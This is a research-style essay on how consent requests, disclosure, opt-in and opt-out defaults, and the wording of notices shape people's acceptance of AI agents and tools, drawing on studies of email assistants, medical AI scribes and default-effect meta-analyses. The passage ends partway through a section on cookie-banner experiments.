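# How disclosure and consent requests shape people's acceptance of AI delegation

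## What does it mean to delegate to an AI with consent and disclosure?

Delegating to an AI means letting it do all or part of a task on a person's behalf. A spam filter fits this description in a limited sense. The question of consent and disclosure has become more pressing with AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or buying things rather than only producing text. An agent's actions often affect people other than its user, and often happen while the user is busy with something else. Whether people accept this depends partly on how well the agent works, what they hear about it beforehand, and whether anyone asks for their agreement.

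A person can connect an AI assistant to their email account and let it read messages, draft replies and send some of them. For example, Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a connector that lets its AI system, Claude, search a Gmail account and draft, send, answer or forward messages. Claude normally asks the account holder to approve each message before sending it. In Auto mode, it can send messages without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss things. On company plans, the plan's owner decides whether employees may turn off these approval requests.

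*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated tasks go wrong, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. It adds that because people give agents vague instructions, they also hand over much of the say in how the agent does the work. An assistant told to "sort things out with the landlord" decides the tone, the concessions and how much private detail to share. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition. That seems too broad, because when a user lets an assistant write to the landlord, the landlord will still expect the user to keep any promises in the email.

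### The user and the counterpart

Two people's acceptance matters here. The user is the person who delegates to the AI. The counterpart is a person who deals with, or is affected by, an AI that someone else has deployed. In the email case, the landlord is the counterpart.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents can access, borrows three similar roles from the law of delegation: the delegator who assigns a duty, the delegate who performs it, and the obligee who has a right to the performance. Counterparts are a wider group than obligees. The user may owe the landlord a reply and owe nothing to the neighbour mentioned in it, yet the email affects the neighbour too. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in which an assistant built for one person drew in others. They use "non-user"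 for people like the neighbour, who never operate the assistant but whose information it handles or whom its output reaches. They attribute part of the problem to how developers build these systems: chat software typically files all human input under a single "user" role, and developers train the model to answer for that user. When such a system needs consent, the user is the obvious person to ask.

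Products ask the user for consent and mainly owe the recipient disclosure. This makes some sense, because the user holds the account and can stop the assistant. Recipients have no veto over the tools a correspondent writes with, just as they have none over a correspondent's use of a secretary. But they do have an interest in knowing that an AI wrote the message (identity disclosure), and what the AI is trying to achieve and for whom (purpose disclosure).

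Counterparts are often not told even that they are dealing with an AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not disclose by default, to their users or to third parties, that they are AI. Practice can differ within a single company. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude joins video calls as a "visible participant", but the company's Gmail help page, which covers the user's approval in detail, contains no step for telling the recipient.

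The person who gives permission may also not be the one who needs help when something goes wrong. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may hold a complete technical record while the passenger has had no notice and has no route to a correction. They went through 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. In 40 they found a clear account of how the agent gets at its tools, and in one a clear way to challenge what it did. (Companies may have controls that they do not publish, as the two researchers acknowledge.)

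Users and counterparts also differ in what they will accept, so a user who goes by personal comfort alone will misjudge some counterparts. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) assigned 169 people the role of a private story's sender, subject or recipient, and told them that either a person or an AI agent was sharing it. Participants judged versions of each message that varied in detail and in how easily a reader could identify the subject. They accepted fewer identifying details when an AI did the sharing, but recipients' reactions were more mixed. When senders shared their own information, an AI made recipients less willing to accept most of the fully identifying versions. When the story was about a third person, an AI made recipients more willing to accept detailed versions that identified nobody.

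Disclosure to the counterpart may not be enough when the AI takes something from them. Many doctors now use tools that record a visit and write up the notes. The doctor is the user and the patient is the counterpart, but the recording holds the patient's voice and secrets, so clinics commonly ask for the patient's consent as well. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says an intervention needs consent when it reaches into a person's body or private sphere and is more than trivial, which would explain this practice. By that test, a recorded examination needs consent, but an automated message about a meeting time does not. An assistant that reads a friend's confession in the user's inbox is probably closer to the recording than most users would guess.

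Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied such recordings at a large New York medical centre. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who had already encountered the technology. Most of these patients still held the physician responsible when AI took the notes. Asked who should be responsible for medical errors linked to the tool, 66 named the physician, 25 the vendor and 11 the hospital.

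### Four arrangements

We can sort the ways of introducing an AI to someone by whether anyone tells the person and by what happens if the person does nothing (the default).

| Arrangement | Does anyone tell the person? | What happens if the person does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Yes | The AI stays off |
| Opt-out | Yes | The AI is on and stays on |
| Active choice | Yes | Nothing goes ahead: the person must answer yes or no, with neither preselected |
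| Silent adoption | No | The AI is on |

With the email assistant, opt-in could be a switch in the settings menu that is off by default. Under opt-out, a banner tells users that the assistant now drafts replies and includes a link to turn it off. Under active choice, users must pick one of two equal buttons on a screen before they can continue. Under silent adoption, the drafts start to appear without notice.

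The same product can put two people under different consent and disclosure arrangements. Someone who connects Claude to Gmail has opted in, and outside Auto mode they opt in again for every message. A landlord who receives one of these messages is under silent adoption, unless the user or the message mentions the AI.

The difference between opt-out and silent adoption is smaller than the table suggests, because a notice that nobody reads leaves people no better informed than no notice at all. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient who sees a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has given tacit consent, because by convention silence in that situation means yes. Presumed consent has no such convention behind it, as in policies that allow doctors to take organs from the dead unless the person had objected. Defenders reply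 that such a policy respects people as long as opting out stays easy, or that most people would have agreed if asked. Critics call the consent a fiction. An email user who read the banner and carried on has perhaps agreed tacitly, but the usage figures count that user the same way as one who never saw the banner and so agreed to nothing.

Any arrangement can still be framed in different ways. Framing means the wording, detail, layout, timing and default of a request or notice. The Gmail feature was framed in two ways as soon as it came out, both accurate. Anthropic told users, "You control when it needs your approval." TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, which reported the announcement and the worried replies to it, said that Claude could send email without asking permission.

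### When a yes counts as consent

The usual starting point for defining consent is the medical account of informed consent, though law has its own tests. Lawrence and colleagues give the core elements of informed consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. These four are enough to show how consent can go wrong. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* sets out seven elements used by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which include the person's competence to decide and a recommended plan.

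Consent is not properly informed when the person has not been told something that matters. The New York researchers showed patients two descriptions of the recording tool. After the basic one, 84 of the 103 patients agreed. After a fuller one, which covered the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved, 57 did. So at least 27 patients who agreed at first no longer did once they knew more.

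People can agree to something without understanding it, even when they have all the information. One physician in the study said of consent forms before a visit that people "sometimes just agree without reading". An email user who turns on Auto mode in the belief that it only writes drafts automatically has made the same kind of mistake. More disclosure may not help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a form listing every serious risk can grow too long to understand. Philosophers disagree about whether consent without understanding is valid. Some hold that the person has not really authorised anything, while others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. If opportunity is enough, an AI company only needs to provide a clear settings page. Otherwise, it has to find out whether its users understood what they switched on. The opportunity standard is much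 easier to apply to millions of users, but the opportunity must be real, and a page that almost nobody opens may not provide one.

Consent can be involuntary even when no one makes a threat. The New York physician who spoke of unread forms also asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Many ethicists think a patient's fear of worse care is enough to invalidate consent, even when the doctor has done nothing to cause it, because the doctor has so much more power. An employee is in a similar position when a manager asks, in front of the team, whether anyone minds the AI taking notes.

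The remaining element, authorisation, is harder to secure with agents than with recording tools. Consent covers an act only as it was described. Suppose the user reads a draft to the landlord and types "looks good", and the assistant sends it. The user knew what the draft contained, understood it and was under no pressure, but had approved the wording and not the sending. The problem grows when tasks have many steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who objected that existing mechanisms treat consent as a single event. In one of their examples, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. Withdrawing consent partway through is also difficult, because another agent further down the chain may carry on as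 if it still had permission. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a request for approval that appears only after the message has been sent records consent too late.

### What studies measure when they measure acceptance

Researchers use "acceptance" to mean at least four things. Uptake is the share of people who have the tool on or in use, whether or not they chose it. Stated willingness is what people say they would agree to. Trust is how far they believe that the AI, or the person using it, is competent and honest. Behaviour with real stakes is what they do when money, health or a working relationship depends on their choice, such as whether a patient refuses to be recorded or a customer still buys.

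Uptake, trust and willingness to delegate can differ within one person. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes handing an inbox over to assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler kept checking the inbox at first, but after a few months trusted the agents' judgement about what mattered enough to give up control. Siegler still rejects every reply they draft, because the objection is to an AI saying things in Siegler's name, not to the quality of the drafts. Uptake is therefore high and trust in the sorting has risen, but willingness to delegate the writing has not changed. This is one columnist's account, but it shows why a question about "using AI for email" is too coarse.

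The medical figures show the same thing on a larger scale. In New York, 77 of the 103 patients said they were comfortable with their doctor using the tool, and 61 did not want the vendor to have their data, so at least 35 must have said both. Many said they were comfortable because they trusted their doctor, which is different from trusting the company that makes the software. Lawrence and colleagues cite the Kaiser Permanente health system in California for comparison. Its clinics put up signs or gave a spoken explanation, and it reported that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, over more than 2.5 million uses. In New York, 45% did not agree after the fuller description.

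Neither number is the true level of acceptance. The New York patients were a small, well-educated group, and some of their answers concerned hypothetical situations in which refusing had no consequences. The Kaiser patients faced a real recording, but a sign on the wall gave them much less information than the fuller script, and refusing meant speaking up in a clinic. The low refusal rate there is equally consistent with widespread contentment and a good deal of unspoken unease. Guo and colleagues describe a related gap between attitudes and behavior, the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value their privacy but share their data anyway, partly for the benefits and partly because they do not notice the risks.

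A change in the arrangement can widen the gap between what people think and what they do. Switching a tool on by default can raise uptake without changing anyone's mind. An honest notice may lower trust in the sender without changing behaviour if the counterpart has no real alternative to dealing with that sender. Uptake hardly measures acceptance among counterparts, because they don't adopt the user's assistant themselves. A landlord who receives an email from the assistant, for example, can believe or doubt it, answer it, or insist on a phone call.

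## Do more people use an AI tool when it is switched on by default?

In most settings that researchers have studied, more people end up with an option when it is switched on by default. Those settings are mostly pensions, organ donation, electricity tariffs and online shopping. There is less evidence on AI products, and in a survey experiment on an AI email app the default made no detectable difference. The results may differ because people stay with defaults for several reasons, only some of which a survey can detect.

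### Why people stay with a default

The usual explanations are effort, implied recommendation and the reference point.

Suppose an email service switches on, by default, an assistant that drafts replies. To turn it off, a user has to notice it, decide against it and find the setting. Leaving it on takes no work, so a user who mildly dislikes the drafts may leave it on for years.

A user may also read the default as advice, assuming the company switched on what suits most people. McKenzie and colleagues showed in 2006 that people draw this kind of inference, and a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, supported the results of all three original studies. The inference depends on trust. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, cite an experiment in which defaults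 had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

The reference point is what a person compares the alternatives with. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone whose inbox already fills with drafts would lose something by turning the assistant off, while someone without it would have to let a company's software into their mailbox to turn it on. Three experiments in *Partitioning default effects* (2011) suggest that the reference point can matter a good deal, because the default changed which questions people asked themselves while deciding and so changed the preference they arrived at.

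If people keep an AI tool on only because switching it off takes effort, the default hasn't changed their opinion of it. But a default can also change their opinion by implying a recommendation or setting a new reference point. A company that looks only at uptake can't tell which of these has happened.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. They measured the effect in standard deviations so that they could compare studies with different outcomes. On average, preselecting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or by 0.63 in a model that accounts for some articles contributing several results. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, uptake averaged 27 percentage points higher under opt-out.

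The results varied widely around that average. Significantly more people took the option under opt-out in 46 of the comparisons, and significantly fewer did in two. The other ten showed no significant difference. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. Most AI tools sold to individuals would fall in the consumer category.

Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design involved each of the three mechanisms. Designs that suggested a recommendation or a status quo had larger effects. Designs in which switching took more effort did not, but the researchers caution against reading much into this because few studies deliberately varied the effort. Governments and companies do vary it. For example, Chile first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

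These averages may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. Filling in eight studies their method estimated to be missing raised the average to 0.80. They add that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these do.

Other researchers have debated the same bias in the wider literature on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. Their figure for defaults was 0.62. They saw signs of publication bias and calculated that severe bias would reduce the average for all nudges almost to zero, but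 they thought the data only partly supported assuming the bias was that severe.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. When they reanalysed the data with a method that weighs several models of publication bias against each other, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Their title is stronger than their result on defaults. They gave no separate figure for defaults, which they group with other "structure" nudges. The estimate for that group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they judged the evidence inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23.

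Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, corrected for the bias in a different way and also found an overall average effect of about zero, but they named defaults as an exception. A separate meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, gives an effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on only 14 results, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

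The research-methods blog Data Colada objected that both the raw and the corrected averages are meaningless because they mix studies with too little in common. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* defends the corrected estimate on the ground that pooling at least shows how much effects differ between studies. By that calculation, the spread stays wide after correction, at 0.32 standard deviations compared with 0.375 before, so particular nudges could work well even if the average one does little.

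A preregistered replication is a cleaner check, because the researchers set their plan before seeing any data. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated a famous experiment in which people imagine moving to a new state and filling in a form that asks whether they want to be organ donors. In the original, 82% agreed when "yes" was the default and 42% when "no" was. In the replication, which had 1,920 participants in all, the figures were 73.5% and 62.5%, so the default still had an effect, but it was 11 points instead of 40.

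The same participants then decided whether to receive notices about future health surveys, and 60.5% agreed under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in. The default made no overall difference, but the wording of the request had a very large effect. Defaults probably raise uptake on average, though by less than the older studies suggest, and the average does not reliably predict the effect for any one product.

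### What the gap between opt-in and opt-out measures

Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its email service, and 25% of users (*a*) would actively say yes to it, 15% (*r*) would actively say no, and the remaining 60% (*i*) would not act.

| Arrangement | Assistant on | Assistant off |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | *a* = 25% | *r* + *i* = 75% |
| Opt-out | *a* + *i* = 85% | *r* = 15% |
| Active choice | 25% plus those of the 60% who say yes | 15% plus those of the 60% who say no |

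The gap between opt-out and opt-in is (*a* + *i*) − *a* = *i*, or 60 points. Users' opinions are the same under both arrangements, so the gap measures how many people don't act and doesn't show what they would prefer.

Either uptake figure can therefore mislead. When the assistant is on by default, the company can truthfully report that 85% of users keep it on, but 60 of every 85 (about 71%) never made a choice about it. When it is off by default, a critic can truthfully report that only 25% of users turned it on, but 60 of every 75 without it (80%) never refused it.

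Active choice, where everyone must answer yes or no, would show how many of the 60 people who don't act unprompted would accept the tool. If they split 25 to 15, like the people who do act, 37.5 of them would say yes and uptake would be 62.5%. If only one in five said yes, uptake would be 37%. The opt-in and opt-out figures would be the same in both cases.

In an organ donation study by Chandrashekar and colleagues, 69.7% of the people who had to choose without a default agreed to donate. Comparing them with the groups that were given a default suggests that 11% of people went along with whichever default they met, and that about 7 in 11 of those people would have agreed to donate if they had had to answer. These estimates are rough because each group had fewer than 500 people.

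Alma Economics' *Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), a report for the British government, cites a trial of an energy-efficient electricity plan that found a gap as wide as the one in the invented example. Of the households enrolled by default, 90% stayed, while 20% of those that had to sign up did so. If the default changed no one's mind, *a* was 20%, *r* was 10% and *i* was 70%.

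That condition may not hold. If 5 of the 15 refusers took the default as advice and kept the assistant, opt-out uptake would be 90%, and 60 points of the 65-point gap would come from inaction and 5 from persuasion. If instead 10 of the 60 were annoyed to find the assistant on and turned it off, the gap would shrink to 50 points.

### A test on an AI email app

Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2025) tested a default on an AI product in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*. In April 2024 they asked 1,734 people, 890 in the United States and 844 in Europe, about Smart-Scan, a hypothetical app that would have access to a user's emails and help the user write better ones.

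The researchers randomly varied three features of the description: whether the user had to activate the app or it came activated; whether the description gave more detail about the privacy risks, including the risk to people the user exchanges emails with; and whether the data was stored in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong. About 145 people read each of the 12 versions.

The default had no detectable effect. People who would have had to activate the app were 1.8 percentage points less willing to use it than those who would have had it activated automatically, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with automatic activation raising willingness by up to about 6 points or lowering it by up to about 3, but not with an effect near the 27 points in the older literature.

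The extra detail about risk lowered willingness by 3.3 points, a difference that could also have been due to chance. This null result is less secure, because the detail did reduce willingness when Brandimarte and colleagues applied stricter rules about which participants to include.

Willingness was 8 to 11 points higher when the data stayed in the EU than when it went to Hong Kong. The lower figure comes from a model that includes people's preference for storage in their own jurisdiction as a separate factor. That preference added another 4 to 6 points, though on closer analysis it was significant only among the Americans.

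People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better than anything in the description. Those who worried about AI or wanted strong data protection were less willing to use the app, and those who trusted others or liked taking risks were more willing. The three features and whether someone was in the American sample together explained 1.6% of the variation in answers. Adding personal characteristics raised this to 30%.

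The null result on defaults doesn't show that an AI company gains nothing by switching its product on for everyone. The researchers asked everyone in the survey whether they would use the app, so there was no equivalent of the 60% who don't act. In effect, both groups faced an active choice and differed only in what they read about activation. This design can detect the effect of an implied recommendation or a changed reference point, but not the effect of the effort needed to change a setting, because participants had no setting to leave alone.

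The result still suggests that hearing Smart-Scan was on by default did little to make it more appealing. People may hesitate to treat a company's default as good advice when the product reads their email.

Participants in a paid survey also have time to think. In four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, White and colleagues (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide. With longer decision times, defaults had a trivial advantage or none. Someone who opens their inbox to answer an urgent message will give a banner about a new assistant a second or two, so their situation is much closer to the hurried condition.

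Alma Economics tested preselection in more realistic conditions, using a mock online shop with 5,889 participants. Participants chose either a delivery option or a protection plan for a product. A control group had to make an active choice, while other groups found the more expensive option already selected. Preselection made people 60% more likely to take the expensive protection plan and 70% more likely to take the expensive delivery. Using colour and placement to make the expensive option merely look preselected had no effect on choices. This fits an explanation based on effort, since choices changed only when people would get the expensive option by clicking through.

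Default effects can appear in hypothetical settings. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no significant difference between field and laboratory studies, and the organ donation replication was also hypothetical. But in both the shop and the organ donation form, participants saw a preselected button and could leave it as it was. A mock email service with Smart-Scan already switched on would therefore be a fairer test than a written description.

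Sign-up for electronic health records has been disappointing in several European countries that use opt-in, and officials are considering opt-out, which would enroll patients by default. Critics fear that patients will see this as manipulation, and that some will stay enrolled but leave out information or enter false information. *Reactance to Opt-Out versus Opt-In Electronic Health/Patient Record Systems?* (Büthe, 2024) describes a planned survey experiment to test for this resentment, with about 4,000 people each in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom and 1,000 in the Netherlands.

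Participants in the trial consider 13 features of a health record, such as electronic prescriptions or access for paramedics. One group says whether they would switch each feature on or leave it off, and the other whether they would leave it on or switch it off. Both answers take the same effort, so any difference between the groups would come from how people feel about the default. The trial registration, last updated in June 2024, lists no results. The same concern applies to AI assistants, because a user who resents the assistant but never turns it off counts toward uptake while sharing as little as possible with it.

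### Having a tool on and using it

A household enrolled in an electricity plan uses it without doing anything more, but an assistant that drafts a reply only when someone clicks a button can be switched on and never used. Suppose that, of every 100 users, 25 wanted the assistant and use it every week, while 60 did nothing about the default, and 5 of those 60 come across the assistant, like it and start using it. The assistant is then enabled on 85% of accounts but used by only 30% of users, so the share of accounts with it enabled overstates use almost threefold.

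Those 5 people count in favour of opt-out, since under opt-in they might never have found a tool that suits them. The other 55 gain nothing, and if the assistant reads their mail in the background to prepare its suggestions, they bear any privacy risk this creates.

Inactive users are worse off when an AI agent acts unprompted. If the agent sorts the inbox, declines meetings and answers routine messages, its actions affect all 60 of them and the people who write to them. These users have delegated the tasks without deciding to. Usage data for such an agent could look excellent, with thousands of messages handled per day, and still show little about whether anyone wanted it. A company could make its figures more informative by separately reporting the tasks that users started and those that the agent started.

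Companies often point out that users can turn a feature off at any time. The organ donation replication has one relevant result, and it is only weak evidence that people agree more readily when a decision isn't permanent. Chandrashekar and colleagues told about half of one sample that their decision would lapse after three years, when they would have to confirm it. Of these, 70.3% agreed to donate, compared with 65.8% of those who got no such message, a difference that could be due to chance.

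With an agent, the off switch also can't recall a message that has already gone to the landlord.

### Defaults that people know about

Many scholars object to defaults because people don't notice their influence. Requiring companies to explain their defaults would answer that objection, but some theorists expected defaults to stop working once they were explained. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such nudges work better "in the dark".

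In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) tested this in two online experiments with about 360 people. Participants received a fixed payment for 11 minutes' work and chose a study from five length categories, with 11 to 13 minutes preselected. One group got no explanation of the default. Another was told why the researchers had preselected that category and that the law required them to explain. A third was given the same reason but told that the researchers were explaining voluntarily.

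| Share who kept the default | No explanation | Explanation required by law | Voluntary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 61% | 57% | 94% |
| Study 2 | 44% | 53% | 71% |

An explanation didn't weaken the default, and a voluntary one strengthened it, though by how much is uncertain. In Study 1 the voluntary explanation was in large type with a brightly coloured frame. Study 2 gave both explanations equal prominence, and the difference between them fell from 38 points to 19. No group saw the list with nothing preselected, so the experiments show how explanations change a default's effect but not how large that effect was to begin with. Also, only a few minutes of participants' time were at stake.

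In the British shopping experiment, by contrast, people who noticed the preselection were 31% less likely to take the expensive option than people who didn't. Alma Economics did not assign people to notice it, so those who did may have been more careful shoppers. The two experiments also differed in who benefited from the preselection. Paunov and colleagues preselected a category that fitted the payment and gave a reason for it, while the mock shop preselected the more expensive option.

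An AI company could probably explain why a feature is on by default without losing many users if the reason is one that users would accept, for example that most testers kept the feature. It would lose more users by saying "we switched this on because we want more people to use it", which may often be the true reason. If so, requiring companies to give the true reason would most hurt those whose defaults benefit users least.

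### Does staying in count as consent?

A company that switches on an assistant for everyone might argue that users who left it on agreed to it, because they knew it was on, knew what it did and could easily have turned it off.

People fail to act for many reasons unrelated to agreement, such as missing the notice or meaning to look at the settings later and forgetting. In the worked example, 60 of the 85 users who "stayed" did nothing. The same 60 would also have done nothing under opt-in, which the company's reasoning would treat as refusal. Since their behaviour is the same in both cases, it can't alone count as agreement in one and refusal in the other. European data protection law likewise doesn't accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent.

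Defenders of opt-out defaults can reply that silence is sometimes consent, as when a patient lets a nurse give an injection without objecting. The patient knows what is about to happen and can easily stop it. An opt-out default could come close to this if the notice were clear and refusing were as easy as accepting.

A better notice would also change the numbers. Suppose it leads 40 of the 60 inactive users to decide, and they split 25 to 15 in favor, as before. Then 50 users have said yes, 30 have said no and 20 haven't acted. Uptake falls to 70%, but it is much better evidence of what people want, because only about 29% of the people with the assistant on never decided, compared with 71% before.

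A company could check how well its own notice works by requiring a random sample of users to choose whether to use the assistant, then comparing their answers with uptake among users who have it on by default. If 70% of the default group keep it on and 45% of the sample say yes, uptake under the default overstates agreement by 25 percentage points.

Even if most people would have said yes to an AI tool, a particular user who missed the notice has not consented to it. This hardly matters for a feature that suggests spellings, and asking everyone would be a nuisance. It matters far more for an agent that reads private correspondence or sends messages in the user's name, because wrongly assuming consent could do real harm and asking once at the start takes little effort. For such an agent, opt-in or active choice seems better than switching it on by default.

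Clear notice and an easy way to turn the tool off also protect only the user. The extra risk information in the Smart-Scan experiment covered the data of people who exchange emails with the user, and the user cannot consent for them by turning the tool on or leaving it on.

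## How do the wording and layout of a consent request change the answer?

A default applies to people who don't answer a consent request. Among those who do answer, the same person may agree to a tool after one request and refuse it after another. This can happen because the requests differ in the information they include or in which answers take extra effort.

### A short description and a longer one

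In the New York study of AI note-taking by Lawrence and colleagues, 81.6% of the 103 patients agreed after a short description of the tool. Agreement among the same patients fell by nearly a third, to 55.3%, after a longer description that added the tool's AI features, the data storage and the companies involved. But the survey's questions about privacy, data use and consent described hypothetical scenarios, so the answers did not determine whether doctors recorded any visits.

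The study also can't show which addition put people off, because the longer description added all of them at once. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to one version, either. Patients probably read the short description first, in which case the longer one may have drawn attention to what the short one left out. Lawrence and colleagues say they cannot identify causes.

Consent rates in real clinics have a different flaw because doctors choose whom to ask. Some of the New York clinicians used the tool selectively, going by a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike it. In Toronto, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors who had used such tools (*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*). One said of using the tool for the first time in a very sensitive appointment, "I usually just don't bring it up." If doctors leave out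 the patients most likely to refuse, a clinic will record few refusals whatever the wording of its script.

A full explanation also takes time. One of the Toronto doctors needed two to five minutes to explain the tool to a new patient, in visits of 10 to 15 minutes. The same doctor could not confidently answer patients' questions about where the data went, and those are the questions patients care about most. In New York, 99 of the 103 patients rated it important to know where the audio was sent, and 101 to know who had access to it. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, asked 55 patients at an English fracture clinic what would make them more comfortable with the technology. Assurances about data protection got the most votes, 23, while a clear consent process got 10.

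### Known and unknown odds

A patient who learns that a company will store the recording still has to guess how likely it is to leak. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how much this guessing matters in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. They had 610 people shop on a simulated website, where a standard basket of products earned 20 coins and a basket personalised by an AI earned 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the personalised basket, people had to hand over personal data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins.

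Half of the participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half learned only that it was between 10% and 50%. Within each half, a control group handed over the same kind of personal data but faced a random surcharge instead of a leak, with the same cost and odds. Any difference between the control groups and the other participants should therefore reflect dislike of the leak itself.

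| Share choosing the AI basket | Chance known to be 30% | Chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random surcharge, no leak | about 50% | 56% |
| Possible leak of preferences, such as attitude to risk | about 50% | 42% |
| Possible leak of age, gender and income | about 50% | 34% |

A possible leak made people less likely to choose the AI basket only when they didn't know the odds. Vague odds alone don't explain this, because the control group with vague odds chose the AI basket as often as any other group.

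Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the odds of a leak assume the worst. If the chance of a leak is 30%, the AI basket is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard basket. A person who minds a leak as much as losing 4 coins will still choose the AI basket. If that person assumes a 50% chance, the AI basket is worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins, the same as the standard one, so even a slight dislike of leaks will lead them to choose the standard basket.

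This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment did not test it directly. With about 100 people in each group, each share has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and the fall to 42% barely reached statistical significance. The researchers point out that a leak to a pricing algorithm is milder than a leak to other people.

Participants were also willing to pay for certainty. People who had chosen the AI basket bid an average of 17.7 coins for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round, although the label could never be worth more than 15.

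A company should replace vague warnings with a number where an honest one exists. But no one can say, for example, how likely an AI agent is to forward the wrong attachment from a particular inbox over the next year. Companies can usually only give an honest range, and ranges put people off.

### Information or alarm?

Companies sometimes defend short consent requests by arguing that long ones frighten people who would be happy with the product. Others reply that people refuse after a longer notice because they have learned something that matters to them.

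The New York figures fit the second explanation better. The longer description covered storage and companies, and 61 of the 103 patients did not want the vendor to have their data. Some of those who changed their answer had presumably just learned that a vendor was involved. But 57 patients agreed to the longer description, so at least 15 must have agreed even though they did not want the vendor to have their data.

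Still, there is some evidence that the request itself alarms some patients. One New York physician reported that some respond with "Why do you have to ask me about this?" and added, "The asking in itself causes suspicion." These patients may infer that since doctors don't usually ask permission to take notes, a doctor who does ask must have a reason, much as people do when they treat a default as advice.

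The length of a consent request alone seems to matter less than one might expect, partly because many people don't read it. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool ran two experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would help train an AI. In five earlier experiments, described in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), people who thought they were training an AI held out for a fairer share, even when this cost them money.

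In the first of the new experiments, some participants could choose whether to opt in to the training and whether to read about how the AI would use their data. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading played like people who had never heard about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and both notices led to the same changes in play.

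These results concern how people played after the notice, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a longer notice makes people refuse. Participants also chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may be the sort who reject unfair offers anyway. But the results may help explain why the extra detail in the Smart-Scan survey moved answers by only about 3 points, while the New York patients' answers moved by 26. The New York patients were taking a paid, hour-long survey about this one tool and had good reason to read closely. People give similar attention to a doctor who explains the tool aloud, but almost none to a settings page.

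An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning four groups to short or long requests, with or without the facts about storage and companies. Harmless detail would pad the long request that left out the facts. If adding the facts raised refusals at either length, people would be responding to the information, whereas if the padding raised refusals, the length would be deterring them. None of these studies made that comparison. Until one does, companies have good reason to shorten their requests but little excuse for cutting the facts that nearly all the New York patients called important.

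### Which buttons people can see

Layout has been easier to study than wording because websites constantly ask visitors to accept cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 American adults to install a browser extension that showed the researchers' own cookie banners. Participants visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. When they reached a new site, the extension could show one of six banners at random, and it passed their answer on to the site where technically possible. The answers therefore had real consequences, and the researchers could compare the same person's responses to different designs.

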